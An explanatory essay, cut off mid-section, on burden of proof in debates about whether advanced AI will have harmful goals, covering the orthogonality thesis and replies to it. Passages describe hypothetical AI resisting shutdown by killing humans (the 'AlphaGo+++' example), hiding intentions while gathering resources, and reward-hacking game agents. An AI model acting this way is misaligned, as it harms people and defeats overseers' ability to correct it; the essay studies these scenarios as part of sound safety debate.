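# Do arguments about dangerous AI goals put the burden of proof on developers?

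## Burdens of proof and the dispute over AI goals

Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) hold that before building or releasing a powerful system, developers must show that it will not have harmful goals. Others reply that whoever predicts a catastrophe must prove it, and that developers may continue until someone does.

The AI systems in question range from those companies sell today to hypothetical ones that would outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Developers train them by using software to adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well. Nobody writes the goals in directly, so it is an open question what goals, if any, a trained system ends up with. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. Capturing a queen is not a final goal for a chess program, because it is a means to checkmate. A system is misaligned if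 its goals differ from those its developers intended. Misaligned goals can be harmless if the difference is trivial, and a system with the intended goals could do great damage if its developers meant it to. The dispute is mostly about goals that are both misaligned and harmful, in systems capable enough to act on them.

Both sides talk about the burden of proof. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that the world would be substantially safer if people expected developers to show that their models are safe, instead of leaving outside auditors to find the dangers. A reader commenting at Human Progress, a newsletter, puts the burden on those who see intelligence itself as the danger. The post and the comment may not be about the same burden.

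### Who must prove, and how much

A burden of proof is an obligation to support a claim, with the consequence that if the support fails, others do not accept the claim, or the person who wanted to act is not allowed to act. A presumption is something people treat as true until someone gives a reason against it. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, take from a computer model of legal argument the point that a full description of a burden must say which side carries it and how much support that side needs. They also list the standards that common-law courts use, from weakest to strongest: a scintilla of evidence, a preponderance of evidence (one side's evidence is more convincing than the other's), clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

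In a criminal trial the accuser carries the burden, at the highest of these standards. A jury left in doubt must acquit, even if nobody has offered any evidence that the defendant is innocent. In drug approval the burden falls on the maker. *Shifting the burden of proof* describes how a pharmaceutical company in the United States must do extensive research, report the risks it finds and get approval from the Food and Drug Administration before selling a drug, though it acknowledges that this description leaves out the several phases of testing. A critic does not have to prove that the drug is harmful to keep it off the market. So no general rule assigns the burden to either accusers or makers. Each arrangement guards against the mistake that its designers feared more. *The Uncertainty of Proof*, for instance, derives the criminal standard from how bad it is to convict an innocent person compared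 with acquitting a guilty one.

Lawyers also distinguish the burden of production from the burden of persuasion. A party with the burden of production must bring some evidence on an issue, or the judge can dispose of the issue without putting it to the jury. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince the jury. The burden of production can pass back and forth during a trial, but the burden of persuasion stays with one party. In many common-law courts, a defendant who pleads self-defence must point to some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then persuade the jury that he was not defending himself. A rule about AI could divide the burdens in the same way. Critics would have to bring enough evidence of a specific danger to make it worth examining, and the developer would then have to persuade the regulator that the system does not pose that danger.

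Which party bears the burden of proof depends on what happens if nobody argues. Walton and Macagno discuss an example from the American jurist John Henry Wigmore in which A wants M to invest in A's property and B wants M to keep the money. M will invest only if convinced that the investment will pay. If A and B both stay silent, M does nothing and B gets the result B wants, so A bears what Wigmore called the risk of nonpersuasion. B still takes some risk by staying silent, because B cannot tell how weak an argument might be enough to persuade M. A developer who needs approval from a licensing authority is in A's position and carries the burden. If developers may instead release whatever they like unless the authority steps in, a critic who wants it to step in carries the burden, even though the evidence about the system could be the same.

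### The debater's burden and the decision burden

The debater's burden is the duty to give reasons for what one asserts in an argument. The decision burden is the duty to give evidence before an act, such as training or releasing a system, may go ahead. Different people can carry the two burdens.

*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* adapts an example from the philosophers Tim Dare and Justine Kingsbury, in which a man who has come to clean a house's gutters finds his own ladder too short and wonders whether to climb the householder's. A fall would be far worse for him than dirty gutters, so he should stay on the ground unless he has good evidence that the ladder will hold. He doesn't need evidence that it is unsafe. If a neighbour calls out that the ladder is certain to collapse, the neighbour has made an assertion and owes a reason for it. If he has none, because he was thinking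 of a different ladder, he has failed to meet his debater's burden, but the man still has no evidence that the householder's ladder will hold.

A critic who claims that a new AI system will turn on its users has to support that claim, and a developer who wants to release the system has to show that it is safe. If the critic's argument fails, that is a good reason to stop believing the critic, but it is not evidence that the system is safe. Much of the disagreement in this debate seems to come from confusing these two burdens. Some people argue that a release may go ahead because nobody has proved that it will end in catastrophe. Others argue that because developers must show safety before release, critics need not support their claim that catastrophe is likely. Both arguments resemble a pattern that the scholar Richard Gaskins found in public argument, which Walton and Macagno quote: "I am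 right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong".

A debater's burden of proof depends on how much they claim. A critic who says only that the developer has not tested for deception has to point to the missing tests. A critic who puts the chance of human extinction at 90 percent has to justify a figure near 90 percent, and a developer who says extinction is impossible has an equally strong claim to support. Both kinds of claim often come up in the same conversation. Max Tegmark and Dean Ball's debate about banning superintelligence, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, included estimates of the probability of doom as well as moratoria, regulation and liability. Whether there should be a moratorium also depends on who has to show what before anyone may build, and an estimate alone does not determine that.

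A decision burden governs how to act, and it is easily mistaken for a verdict about the facts. In a variant of the ladder example in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, an insurer lets a man climb a ladder only if it passes a particular test. If nobody runs the test, he may still rationally believe that the ladder is safe, but he should not climb it. Bodlović (2020), in *Presumptions, burdens of proof, and explanations*, similarly distinguishes cognitive from practical presumptions. "The Earth is round" is a cognitive presumption, which people start from because the evidence for it is overwhelming. "The defendant is innocent" is a practical presumption, which courts adopt to reduce the number of innocent people they convict, and it would be a poor guide to how many defendants are guilty. A rule that treated AI systems as unsafe until their developers showed otherwise would be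 a practical presumption, so an official could apply it to a system that she privately thought harmless.

Having evidence is also different from showing it. A visitor to the United States always needs a visa, but has to produce it only when an officer at the airport asks. Someone climbing a ladder alone needs good evidence that it is safe, but doesn't have to show that evidence to anyone. Much the same is true of a developer that decides for itself whether to release a system, but one that needs a regulator's permission has to hand the evidence over. People who ask developers to "prove safety" do not always say whether they want developers to have the evidence or to show it.

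### Possible and probable

Arguments about AI goals often depend on what could happen, and "could" has several meanings. An event is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, physically possible if it would break no law of nature, and practically possible if someone could bring it about with the means, knowledge and time that people actually have. A journey faster than light is logically possible but, as far as physicists know, physically impossible. A solid gold ball a kilometre across is physically possible, but nobody could make one because there is not nearly enough gold within reach. Whatever is practically possible is also physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is also logically possible, but the reverse does not follow.

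Showing that an outcome is practically possible doesn't establish how likely it is. Any ticket in a lottery could win, but its probability of winning may be one in ten million. Probability comes in degrees and changes with the evidence, so two people can agree that an outcome is practically possible while one puts its probability at one in two and the other at one in a million.

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. On this view, an extremely capable system whose final goal is to count blades of grass is coherent. Whether present training methods could produce such a system is a separate question, as is how likely they are to do so. Anyone forecasting catastrophe needs to answer the question about likelihood.

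*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* examines a rule that the philosopher Bill Lycan proposed for arguments about possibility. Lycan holds that anyone who says something is impossible, when it is not obviously impossible, owes an argument. Read strongly, the rule would allow people to believe that the thing is possible without any evidence, which the paper describes as very controversial. On a weaker reading, those who think it possible need not add to their case until an opponent offers something new. Even on the weaker reading, someone who says that a highly capable AI system could not have harmful goals owes an argument in the debate, and so does someone who says that no one could ever control such a system. But the side the rule favours can conclude only that something is possible, not how probable it is.

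### Whether arguing about burdens is worthwhile

Some participants in online discussions of AI risk regard debate over the burden of proof as a distraction. They say no experiment or deduction could show who bears the burden, so people can argue about it forever. They think each side should instead state its starting probability and what evidence would change it.

The rules that scholars have proposed for assigning the burden of proof give this complaint some support. Bodlović lists several. The burden might fall on whoever raises the matter first, says something controversial, or makes a positive claim. It might also fall on the party with better access to the evidence, or on the party with less bias. The last two rules conflict when someone sells a used car. The seller knows the car's condition best but has a motive to hide its faults, so there is a case for making the buyer investigate.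 Similarly, an AI developer knows far more about its system than any outsider and stands to profit from releasing it. The burden would fall on the developer if access to evidence took priority and on an outsider if freedom from bias did, and the rules alone don't settle which should.

A more principled objection is that neither side can need a stronger case than the other when the only aim is to find the truth. Someone with that aim should believe each claim to the degree that the evidence supports it, and whatever raises the probability of a claim lowers the probability of its denial by the same amount. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* accepts this reasoning for the evidence that people need to have, and so do Dare and Kingsbury, who think legitimate uneven burdens are rarer than most people suppose.

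The most useful reply comes from a 2007 article on the role of the burden of proof in argumentation, by the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford. A court needs a threshold, such as reasonable doubt, at which the verdict changes, because it has to reach a practical decision. A discussion often aims only to raise or lower someone's degree of belief, and then it may not matter whether the belief passes any particular point. For example, an argument might raise a reader's estimate of the chance of disaster from 5 percent to 8 percent. In a seminar, the discussion may not need to go further. An official who must grant or refuse a licence needs to know whether 8 percent is too much, and what to do if the evidence is too thin to give any figure. Burdens of proof make sense there because the official has to make a decision. On this account, people who find talk of burdens fruitless are largely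 right about open-ended argument over the future of AI, but wrong about licensing.

Hahn and Oaksford also accused theorists of argument of a "hasty transference" of burden of proof from the courtroom to ordinary conversation. Walton and Macagno reject the charge. They argue that trials and everyday attempts at persuasion share a structure. In both, the issue and the standard of proof hold for the whole exchange, while smaller burdens shift between the sides as each argument is answered. They concede that many everyday exchanges are fragments in which nobody has agreed on an issue or a standard. This seems true of much argument about AI.

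Debaters do have a burden of proof in a modest sense. Someone who says that dinosaurs are extinct does not have to defend the claim, but someone who denies it does, because conversation would be hopeless if everyone had to argue for everything. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* compares this kind of burden to the advice to answer questions when asked. That advice is sensible for keeping a discussion in order, but it cannot determine whether a company may release a system.

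### What each side offers as evidence

If both sides accepted the same kinds of evidence, whichever side bore the burden of proof would at least know what it had to show. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) examined the kinds of premise each side uses, based on transcripts of 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that often covers AI, up to April 2025. Two language models independently broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones, and a third model compared and merged the results. The models sorted the premises into present or past facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and moral judgements. The analysis produced 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, of which 82 concerned the risk that AI destroys humanity (existential risk). Of those 82, 43 were pessimistic, 26 optimistic and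 13 neutral.

On existential risk, facts made up 47.7 percent of the optimists' premises on average. The pessimists relied more than the optimists on causal claims (31.3 percent of their premises), forecasts (19.4 percent) and moral judgements (17.7 percent). Truong and colleagues conclude that pessimists argue from mechanisms to predictions about the future, and optimists from what people can already demonstrate. If so, a dispute over the burden of proof can easily stall. An optimist who wants demonstrated facts will think a pessimist with a mechanism and a forecast has offered no evidence, while the pessimist will think the optimist is asking for evidence that could arrive only after the disaster.

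The contrast is weaker than it looks, though. When Truong and colleagues ran regressions over all 1,130 conclusions, allowing for differences between topics, optimists and pessimists did not differ significantly from neutral speakers in their share of factual premises. Optimistic conclusions rested on fewer causal claims but involved somewhat more forecasts. The finding that optimists rely mainly on facts comes from the raw averages for 69 arguments about extinction, and may not be typical of optimists about AI. The study also counts what guests said in conversation, which is only a rough guide to what evidence they would accept.

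Truong and colleagues then paired every optimistic argument about extinction with every pessimistic one and had the models find the earliest premise on which each pair conflicted. They found a real disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs. It began with a causal claim in 36.9 percent of them, a forecast in 26.7 percent, a fact in 18.8 percent, a definition in 17.3 percent and a moral judgement in 1.2 percent. These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the pairs reuse the same 69 arguments and a single unusual guest can appear in dozens of them. The classification is also debatable. In one pair, the AI researcher Yann LeCun holds that designers can control how AI behaves, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy holds that controlling superintelligence is fundamentally impossible. The models classified this as a disagreement about facts, but it could equally be about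 causes, and Yampolskiy's side is a claim about what is possible. Still, moral judgements account for so few of the disagreements that some misclassification would hardly affect the finding that very few of these speakers disagreed about whether human extinction would be bad.

The causal disagreements were mostly about whether people design AI and can therefore control it, or whether it emerges from a process whose results nobody can foresee. Truong and colleagues think that experiments or simulations could directly address a few of the questions, such as what effect regulation has. They expect research to narrow the range of reasonable answers about whether safeguards will work, but not to settle the question. They expect evidence to help very little in determining whether the danger is inherent in advanced AI or comes from human misuse. Someone may have to decide about a system while questions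 of that last kind are still open, and the outcome then depends on what the rules presume.

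## What possibility arguments about AI goals prove

The best-known possibility argument about AI goals is for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), describing intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence, which would far exceed people in nearly every intellectual field, could be extremely good at all three and have no final goal except making paperclips.

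Bostrom begins by arguing that all human minds form a small cluster among the minds that could exist, so an intelligent machine might not resemble the very clever person people tend to imagine. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, yet their brains had nearly the same structure. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury and its offspring because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

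His positive reason is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. A program that finds the fastest route to a hospital will also find the fastest route out of town for a bank robber, and improving the program helps both drivers equally.

Bostrom defends the thesis against the obvious objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is right and be moved to act on it. The objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without some desire. Philosophers still dispute Hume's view, so Bostrom offers three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. The agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might be highly intelligent and never form those beliefs. Or its mind might be so alien that it contains nothing like human beliefs and desires. Bostrom argues similarly that an agent could be intelligent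 without being fully rational, using Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not care about any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. Perhaps the man is irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at planning.

Each of these replies is about what is possible, and Bostrom explains in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility. It doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal would be easy in practice, whether the goal was arbitrary or respectful of people. He also doesn't think the thesis makes goals unpredictable. If the designers are competent, for example, an observer can predict the system's goal from what they intended. He concludes that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, which does follow from the thesis. His further claim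 that a system that cares only about calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare is about engineering and needs separate evidence.

### Armstrong's argument in three steps

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defends a narrower thesis at greater length in *General purpose intelligence* (2013). He concedes that the original thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is will not achieve much. He sets such cases aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. His argument has three steps, which move roughly from logical towards practical possibility.

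Armstrong's argument starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that learns from what it observes and chooses the actions that bring it the most reward. No computer could carry out the calculations, but the description works with any reward signal, so for any measurable goal there is, in theory, an extremely capable agent that pursues it. Armstrong then imagines asking such an agent, with its unlimited resources, to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue the same goal. If it succeeds, that machine is the agent he is looking for, and it doesn't matter that the designer is impossible. Someone who denies that every goal has such a machine must say that, for some goal, a whole society could spend a million years trying to design one and would fail. Armstrong finds this extraordinary, but it is not a contradiction, and an opponent could reply that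 the imagined designer would fail too.

The second step is about machines with roughly human abilities. Armstrong argues that if engineers can build one at all, they could probably give it any goal that some human has had, including the goals of saints and serial killers. To extend the argument to goals no human has had, he uses the example of a person with a gun to his head, who will work hard at almost any task. The threat does not change how intelligent he is. A designer could reproduce this arrangement inside one program by having a simple component measure progress on the task and punish the rest of the program for falling behind. The program as a whole would then pursue the task, however strange it was.

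Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable at the third step, which concerns superhuman machines. These would have to come from some process, such as an AI repeatedly improving itself, which might not be able to produce machines with every goal. He says the thesis could fail because large categories of goals are out of reach (incompleteness), or because every superintelligence that people design ends up with one of a few goals (convergence). He thinks convergence is very unlikely because designers who saw it coming would try to prevent it, and all of them would have to fail. He also argues that anyone who rejects the thesis must believe nobody could build an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions. If an oracle existed, a machine with ordinary abilities and any goal could use it to predict the result of each action, then choose the one that best served its goal.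 Armstrong admits that his case against incompleteness is weaker. He says his results make the thesis more likely to hold for agents people could build, but do not prove it.

The earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*, posted online, opened by challenging the instinctive thought that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine. The paper would succeed, the draft said, if it forced people who think this to give positive arguments for it instead of assuming it as the default. That is a reasonable thing to ask of the other side in a debate. But the draft also said that readers could assume the thesis in its theoretical form until somebody named a goal and argued strongly that no capable agent could have it. This would make the thesis itself the default, and the published version leaves the sentence out.

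### The thesis and its mirror

In arguments about danger, only part of the orthogonality thesis is needed:

- There is at least one possible agent such that it is highly intelligent and its final goals are harmful.

It has a mirror:

- There is at least one possible agent such that it is highly intelligent and its final goals are benign.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed looking for an opposite possibility of this kind as one test of arguments from mere possibility. Here both statements can be true, and anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should accept both, because "more or less any final goal" includes benign ones. Armstrong's argument from the range of human goals supports the possibility of a machine with a saint's aims as much as one with a torturer's.

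If a highly intelligent agent could be harmful, then intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness, and if one could be benign, it doesn't guarantee harm. This means only that such agents are possible, which is compatible with any view about how often highly intelligent systems would turn out harmful or benign.

Whether a possibility argument refutes a guarantee also depends on what the guarantee covers. If a philosopher says that a wicked superintelligence is incoherent, a coherent description of one refutes her. But if a developer says its training method will never produce a system with harmful goals, the paperclip maker is no counterexample, because the developer's claim is not about every possible agent. A critic would need to describe a system with harmful goals that this method could produce. Similarly, a pessimist who says that nobody will ever build a safe superintelligence can agree that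 one is logically possible.

### Possible, likely, independent

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims. The weakest, which Bostrom and Armstrong argued for, is that almost any level of intelligence could be paired with almost any goal. A stronger claim is that advanced AI has a substantial chance of having harmful goals, so developers should be cautious until they can be very confident that it won't. The strongest is that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, so knowing how intelligent a system is doesn't help you predict its goals.

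Two traits can be possible in every combination without being independent. A person of any adult height can have any first language, but adults in the Netherlands are on average much taller than adults in Indonesia, so someone who learns only that a stranger is very tall should think it a little more likely that the stranger speaks Dutch. Similarly, every pairing of intelligence and goals could be possible even if the two are strongly correlated in the systems people actually build. Nearly all developers want systems that don't destroy the world, and if they are good at getting what they want, highly capable systems will mostly have benign goals. But if harmful goals are easy to produce by accident, highly capable systems could mostly have harmful ones.

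Critics complain that some people who worry about AI defend the claim about possibility when challenged, then argue as if they had established likelihood or independence. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument. It would be hard to measure how common this is, but the wording of the original papers makes it easy to do. Statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated, and "freely vary" also suggests independence. Armstrong also states a weaker version of his thesis, in which high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint" on what goals an agent could have. His arguments support this version if it means that few pairings of intelligence and goals are impossible, but not if it means that knowing a system is intelligent barely changes the odds that it has a particular goal.

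He does not seem to have been confused himself. He writes that the first AIs will come from a specific team using specific methods, which will probably aim at a narrow range of the possible goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that they cannot rely on intelligence to supply good goals and will have to work at instilling them. That advice makes sense only if designers can affect which goals a system ends up with.

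The claim about likelihood also combines a forecast with a rule. The forecast is that there is a substantial chance of harm, which a debater has to support. The rule is that developers should be cautious until they are confident. This places a decision burden on developers, and whether they should carry it depends on how much they stand to gain or destroy as well as on the chance of harm. A proof that harmful goals are possible establishes neither the size of the chance nor the rule. Counting arguments go from the claim that most possible goals are harmful to the conclusion that harmful goals are likely, often with independence as an unstated premise.

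### How far a proof can move an estimate

An invented example shows what a possibility proof can do to someone's estimate. Ana thinks there is a 40 percent chance that intelligence guarantees benevolence. If it doesn't, she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the first superintelligence will have harmful goals. Her overall estimate of harm is

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, or 12 percent.

Ana then reads and accepts a proof that a highly intelligent agent with harmful goals is possible. She can no longer believe in the guarantee, so she raises her estimate of the chance of harm to 20 percent. Her friend Ben never believed in the guarantee and has always put the chance at 20 percent. He also reads and accepts the proof, but his estimate stays at 20 percent.

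If *g* is the probability that someone gives to the guarantee, and *h* is the probability of harm without the guarantee, then the overall probability of harm is (1 − *g*) × *h*. A sound proof reduces *g* to zero but doesn't change *h*. A reader who was 90 percent sure of the guarantee, and otherwise shared Ana's views, would go from 2 percent to 20 percent. But the proof can't raise anyone's overall probability of harm above *h*, which readers have to estimate from other evidence, such as how developers train systems and how often training goes wrong. If *h* is one in a million, the proof raises the overall probability only to one in a million.

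The full orthogonality thesis also rules out the guarantee of harm, so it can lower estimates of harm. Carla gives 40 percent to "intelligence guarantees goodness", 10 percent to "intelligence guarantees harm" and 50 percent to neither. If neither is true, she agrees with Ana that the chance of harm is 20 percent. Her overall estimate is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2, which is 20 percent. When she accepts the thesis, she gives up both guarantees and her estimate stays at 20 percent.

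Readers rarely treat a philosophical argument as a proof. In the comments on Armstrong's draft, one reader suggested that an AI might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond some point, and that this ability might lead every such AI to the same goal. Armstrong answered that he was trying to show this was very unlikely, not impossible. The reader replied that he still thought it more probable than that, and that the paper had hardly changed his mind. If Ana lowered *g* from 40 percent to 5 percent in response to the argument, she would end at 19 percent, but if she barely lowered it, like this reader, she would stay near 12 percent. So even a possibility argument's effect depends on how probable people find its premises.

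### Do the thesis and the danger involve the same intelligence?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon doubt that the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, can support the arguments about catastrophe that rely on it. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they reconstruct the usual argument from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the orthogonality thesis is true. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. They think each premise is true if read charitably, but that the two readings use different senses of "intelligence". The premise about control needs general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis needs only instrumental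 intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary and vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. In the usual stories, such a system works out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. To reach these conclusions, it has to reason about more than the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can do this would never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. A program that can think only about Go is not going to end humanity, but one that can think about everything else should also be able to think about its own goals, as people do, and people sometimes change their goals as a result.

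In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could think about whether its goal was a good one. But to decide whether to change it, the system would need a standard for comparing goals, and the standard it has is its present goal. A system whose goal is to have more paperclips would change that goal only if doing so led to more paperclips, which it almost never would. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the system adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The system rewrites its goal because that leads to more paperclips.

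This is a good answer to the charge of ambiguity, since it describes a system that can think about anything and still keep a terrible goal. But it assumes that a final goal can be fixed in this way. Häggström recalls that the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the system couldn't simply see that preserving ecosystems was better. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, paperclips had never been its final goal. He now admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because part of the dispute is whether such stable final goals are possible. They might not be possible if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them must act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't think he can rule it out.

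Häggström therefore gives the Tall Order some probability, and concludes that it reduces the risk of catastrophe but not to zero. This is Ana's calculation, with the Tall Order as her guarantee. He points out that even the Tall Order wouldn't guarantee human survival, because replacing us with happier beings might be morally better. He defines a risk as a nonzero probability that something will go wrong, so by his definition the argument for existential risk still succeeds. But by that standard a great many things pose an existential risk, and the conclusion is too weak to guide anyone's decisions. Häggström adds that by "nonzero" he does not mean "tiny", and that his own estimate for the next hundred years is about 10 percent. He defends that figure at length in a book, and it could not be derived from the orthogonality thesis alone.

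Even if Müller and Cannon are right, developers would not have shown that their systems are safe. The two philosophers more or less say so themselves, warning that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. They also accept that they may have made a mistake or missed a better argument, and that the risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

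### Knowing what is right without caring

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, by separating moral understanding from moral motivation. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do, and might write superb papers on ethics, but it doesn't follow that it would want to do what it ought to do. Evidence that intelligence brings skill at moral reasoning therefore doesn't count against the thesis.

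Moral internalists hold, in the strong version that Dung considers, that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41 percent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 65 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. If both views are true and a superintelligence could learn the moral truths, it seems that it would have to be motivated to act well. Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists can agree that an ethics professor might lecture brilliantly without caring about behaving well, but they would deny that he was sincerely making moral judgements. An internalist could say the same about a superintelligence that said killing was wrong and then killed everyone,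 but that would not make it any less dangerous.

The philosopher Peter Railton raises a different challenge. He suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, systems that become highly intelligent would tend to acquire moral abilities along the way. Dung recognizes that this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom stated it, but that it would still undermine the case for existential risk, because harmful goals would be unlikely. He again replies that having moral abilities is different from being motivated to use them. That is enough to show that a system could have the abilities without the motivation. It is less clear that it answers Railton, whose suggestion is about what usually happens. One would have to study how systems learn to find out how often they gain the abilities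 without the motivation.

Dung says that to undermine the thesis, an opponent would have to show that a system cannot have, or cannot learn, certain problem-solving abilities unless it has particular final goals. He thinks present methods give some reason to expect the opposite. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts a system to collect as much reward as possible, and the designers can reward almost anything. Some systems trained on video games have learned to circle endlessly, picking up points, instead of playing the game as the designers intended. If a system's goal is whatever its reward encourages, these systems are very good at pursuing a worthless goal.

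This evidence is better than a thought experiment because engineers have built the systems, but those systems still fall well short of superintelligence. Dung leaves open whether designers could use just any reward to train a system to solve a wide range of real-world problems, and whether the reasoning applies to systems trained in other ways. He also says his argument doesn't show how hard it is to design an advanced system with morally appropriate goals. He thinks there would be a significant risk of catastrophe if superintelligence is likely to arrive and harmless goals are very difficult to instil, but he describes both as strong assumptions.

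### Asking for a probability and a date

In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of AI, listed four statements and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of them he denied. The first was the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky took to imply that AIs are "not automatically nice". The second was that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and hide its intentions. The third was that AI might gain abilities very quickly, and the fourth was that the first three together make unfriendly AI a critical problem. This question puts the debater's burden on Caplan, who must reject one of the statements or accept the conclusion.

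Caplan accepted the second statement and agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. But he called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or species is automatically nice, and certainly not humanity. He argued that Yudkowsky needed a stronger premise to reach his conclusion, something like "AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He made a similar complaint about the third statement. Every scenario includes a "possibility" of rapid progress, so he wished Yudkowsky had given an unconditional probability with a time frame. Like Ben in the earlier example, Caplan had never believed in the guarantee, so an argument against it gave him no reason to change his mind.

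Caplan found the stronger premise plausible, but only because he expected governments to build un-nice AIs on purpose, and this scared him no more than un-nice governments already did. A reader objected that Caplan had agreed to the second statement too quickly. If an AI with almost any goal has reasons to seize resources, people could make a dangerous one by accident, even without a malevolent government. This objection seems right, and it means Caplan owed more of an argument for his low level of concern. It does not establish how probable such an accident is.

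Yudkowsky answered in the comments that "possibility" doesn't mean anything and that only probabilities matter. On timing, he said that he did not know the year and that nobody else had good knowledge of it. If forced to infer an estimate from his own behaviour, he said, he seemed to be planning for 8 to 40 years. He gave no figure in that comment for the chance that an AI would have harmful goals. It is reasonable to ask for a rough range of years, because a probability with no period attached is hard to compare with anyone else's. Demanding an exact year would be unfair, since someone can have good reason to expect an event without knowing when it will happen.

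Yudkowsky's concession applies to optimists too. Someone who claims that intelligence guarantees good goals now has to answer Bostrom, Armstrong and Dung, most directly by finding the dependence of abilities on goals that Dung describes. None of them refutes the weaker claim that AI will probably have good goals, but an optimist needs evidence for "probably", just as a pessimist does. Armstrong expected such evidence to accumulate. In his draft, he called the orthogonality thesis a reflection of what people did not yet know about how AI would develop. He expected the range of goals worth taking seriously to narrow as people learned how developers would build AI and whether they could give it the goals they wanted. Just before the first AIs arrived, he wrote, the thesis would have "pretty much collapsed", and the most likely outcome would be some particular set of goals, either the intended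 ones or specific mistakes.

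## How to test an argument from mere possibility

The orthogonality thesis concludes that a highly intelligent system could have harmful goals. People who want to halt AI development often start from that possibility and conclude that nobody should build such a system. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, studied arguments of this kind in the debate about nanotechnology, which works with matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. He calls them mere possibility arguments. The negative form is:

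- A can lead to B.
- B should not happen.
- So A should not happen.

In the positive form, B should happen, and the conclusion is that A should happen too. If A is developing advanced AI, B might be human extinction in the negative form and a cure for cancer in the positive form.

Sometimes a person who says that something could happen can also say how likely it is. In a dialogue that Hansson invents, a friend tells a smoker that cigarettes can kill him, and the smoker answers that, according to the newspapers, so can eggs, meat and milk. The friend replies that those dangers are all quite uncertain, whereas about half of smokers die early from smoking. The friend has replaced a possibility with a probability, which is what Caplan wanted Yudkowsky to do. Hansson is mainly interested in cases where people know too little to do this.

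### When a bare possibility is enough

Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should obviously put it down. People have often died from guns that everyone thought were empty, so the warning arguably draws on some evidence about likelihood. But the visitor doesn't need to estimate the probability, because he loses nothing worth having by leaving the trigger alone.

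Hansson contrasts this with an argument for stopping research on tiny devices that would carry drugs to a particular organ. The devices might have severe toxic effects that doctors would discover only after many years. But they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do, so stopping the research could do great harm.

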